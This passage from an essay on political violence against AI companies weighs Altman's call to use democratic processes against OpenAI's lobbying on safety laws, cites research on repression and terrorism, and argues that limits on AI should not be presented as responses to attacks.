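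Altman also says that people should work through the democratic process, however slow and messy it is. Platformer's columnist agrees that people who think votes and laws can restrain AI companies will be less likely to turn to violence, but accuses OpenAI of obstructing such laws. The company lobbied against a California safety bill, which the governor vetoed, and pressed the European Union to weaken the AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for some serious harms. Lobbying is a lawful part of democracy and doesn't stop others from using the democratic process, but OpenAI's lobbying makes the advice to trust that process less convincing.

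Historical research gives the argument some support. Donatella della Porta's *Social Movements, Political Violence, and the State* (1995) examined left-wing militants in Italy and West Germany and found that harsh policing of protest helped push some of them underground. But Erica Chenoweth reported in 2010 that democracies with more political competition tended to suffer more terrorism. Open institutions may keep most angry people peaceful without stopping the few who would attack anyway.

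That is a reason to keep protest legal and listen to protesters, but it would be a mistake to promise that regulation will end the attacks. Campaigners who tell legislators that there will be more violence unless they regulate AI also come very close to one of the phrases on Mowshowitz's list, that violence is the inevitable result of not stopping the companies.

Legislators have a similar problem, because if they presented a limit on AI as a response to a firebombing, they would teach the next attacker that firebombing works. People who want such a limit should defend it with reasons that would be just as strong without the attack.
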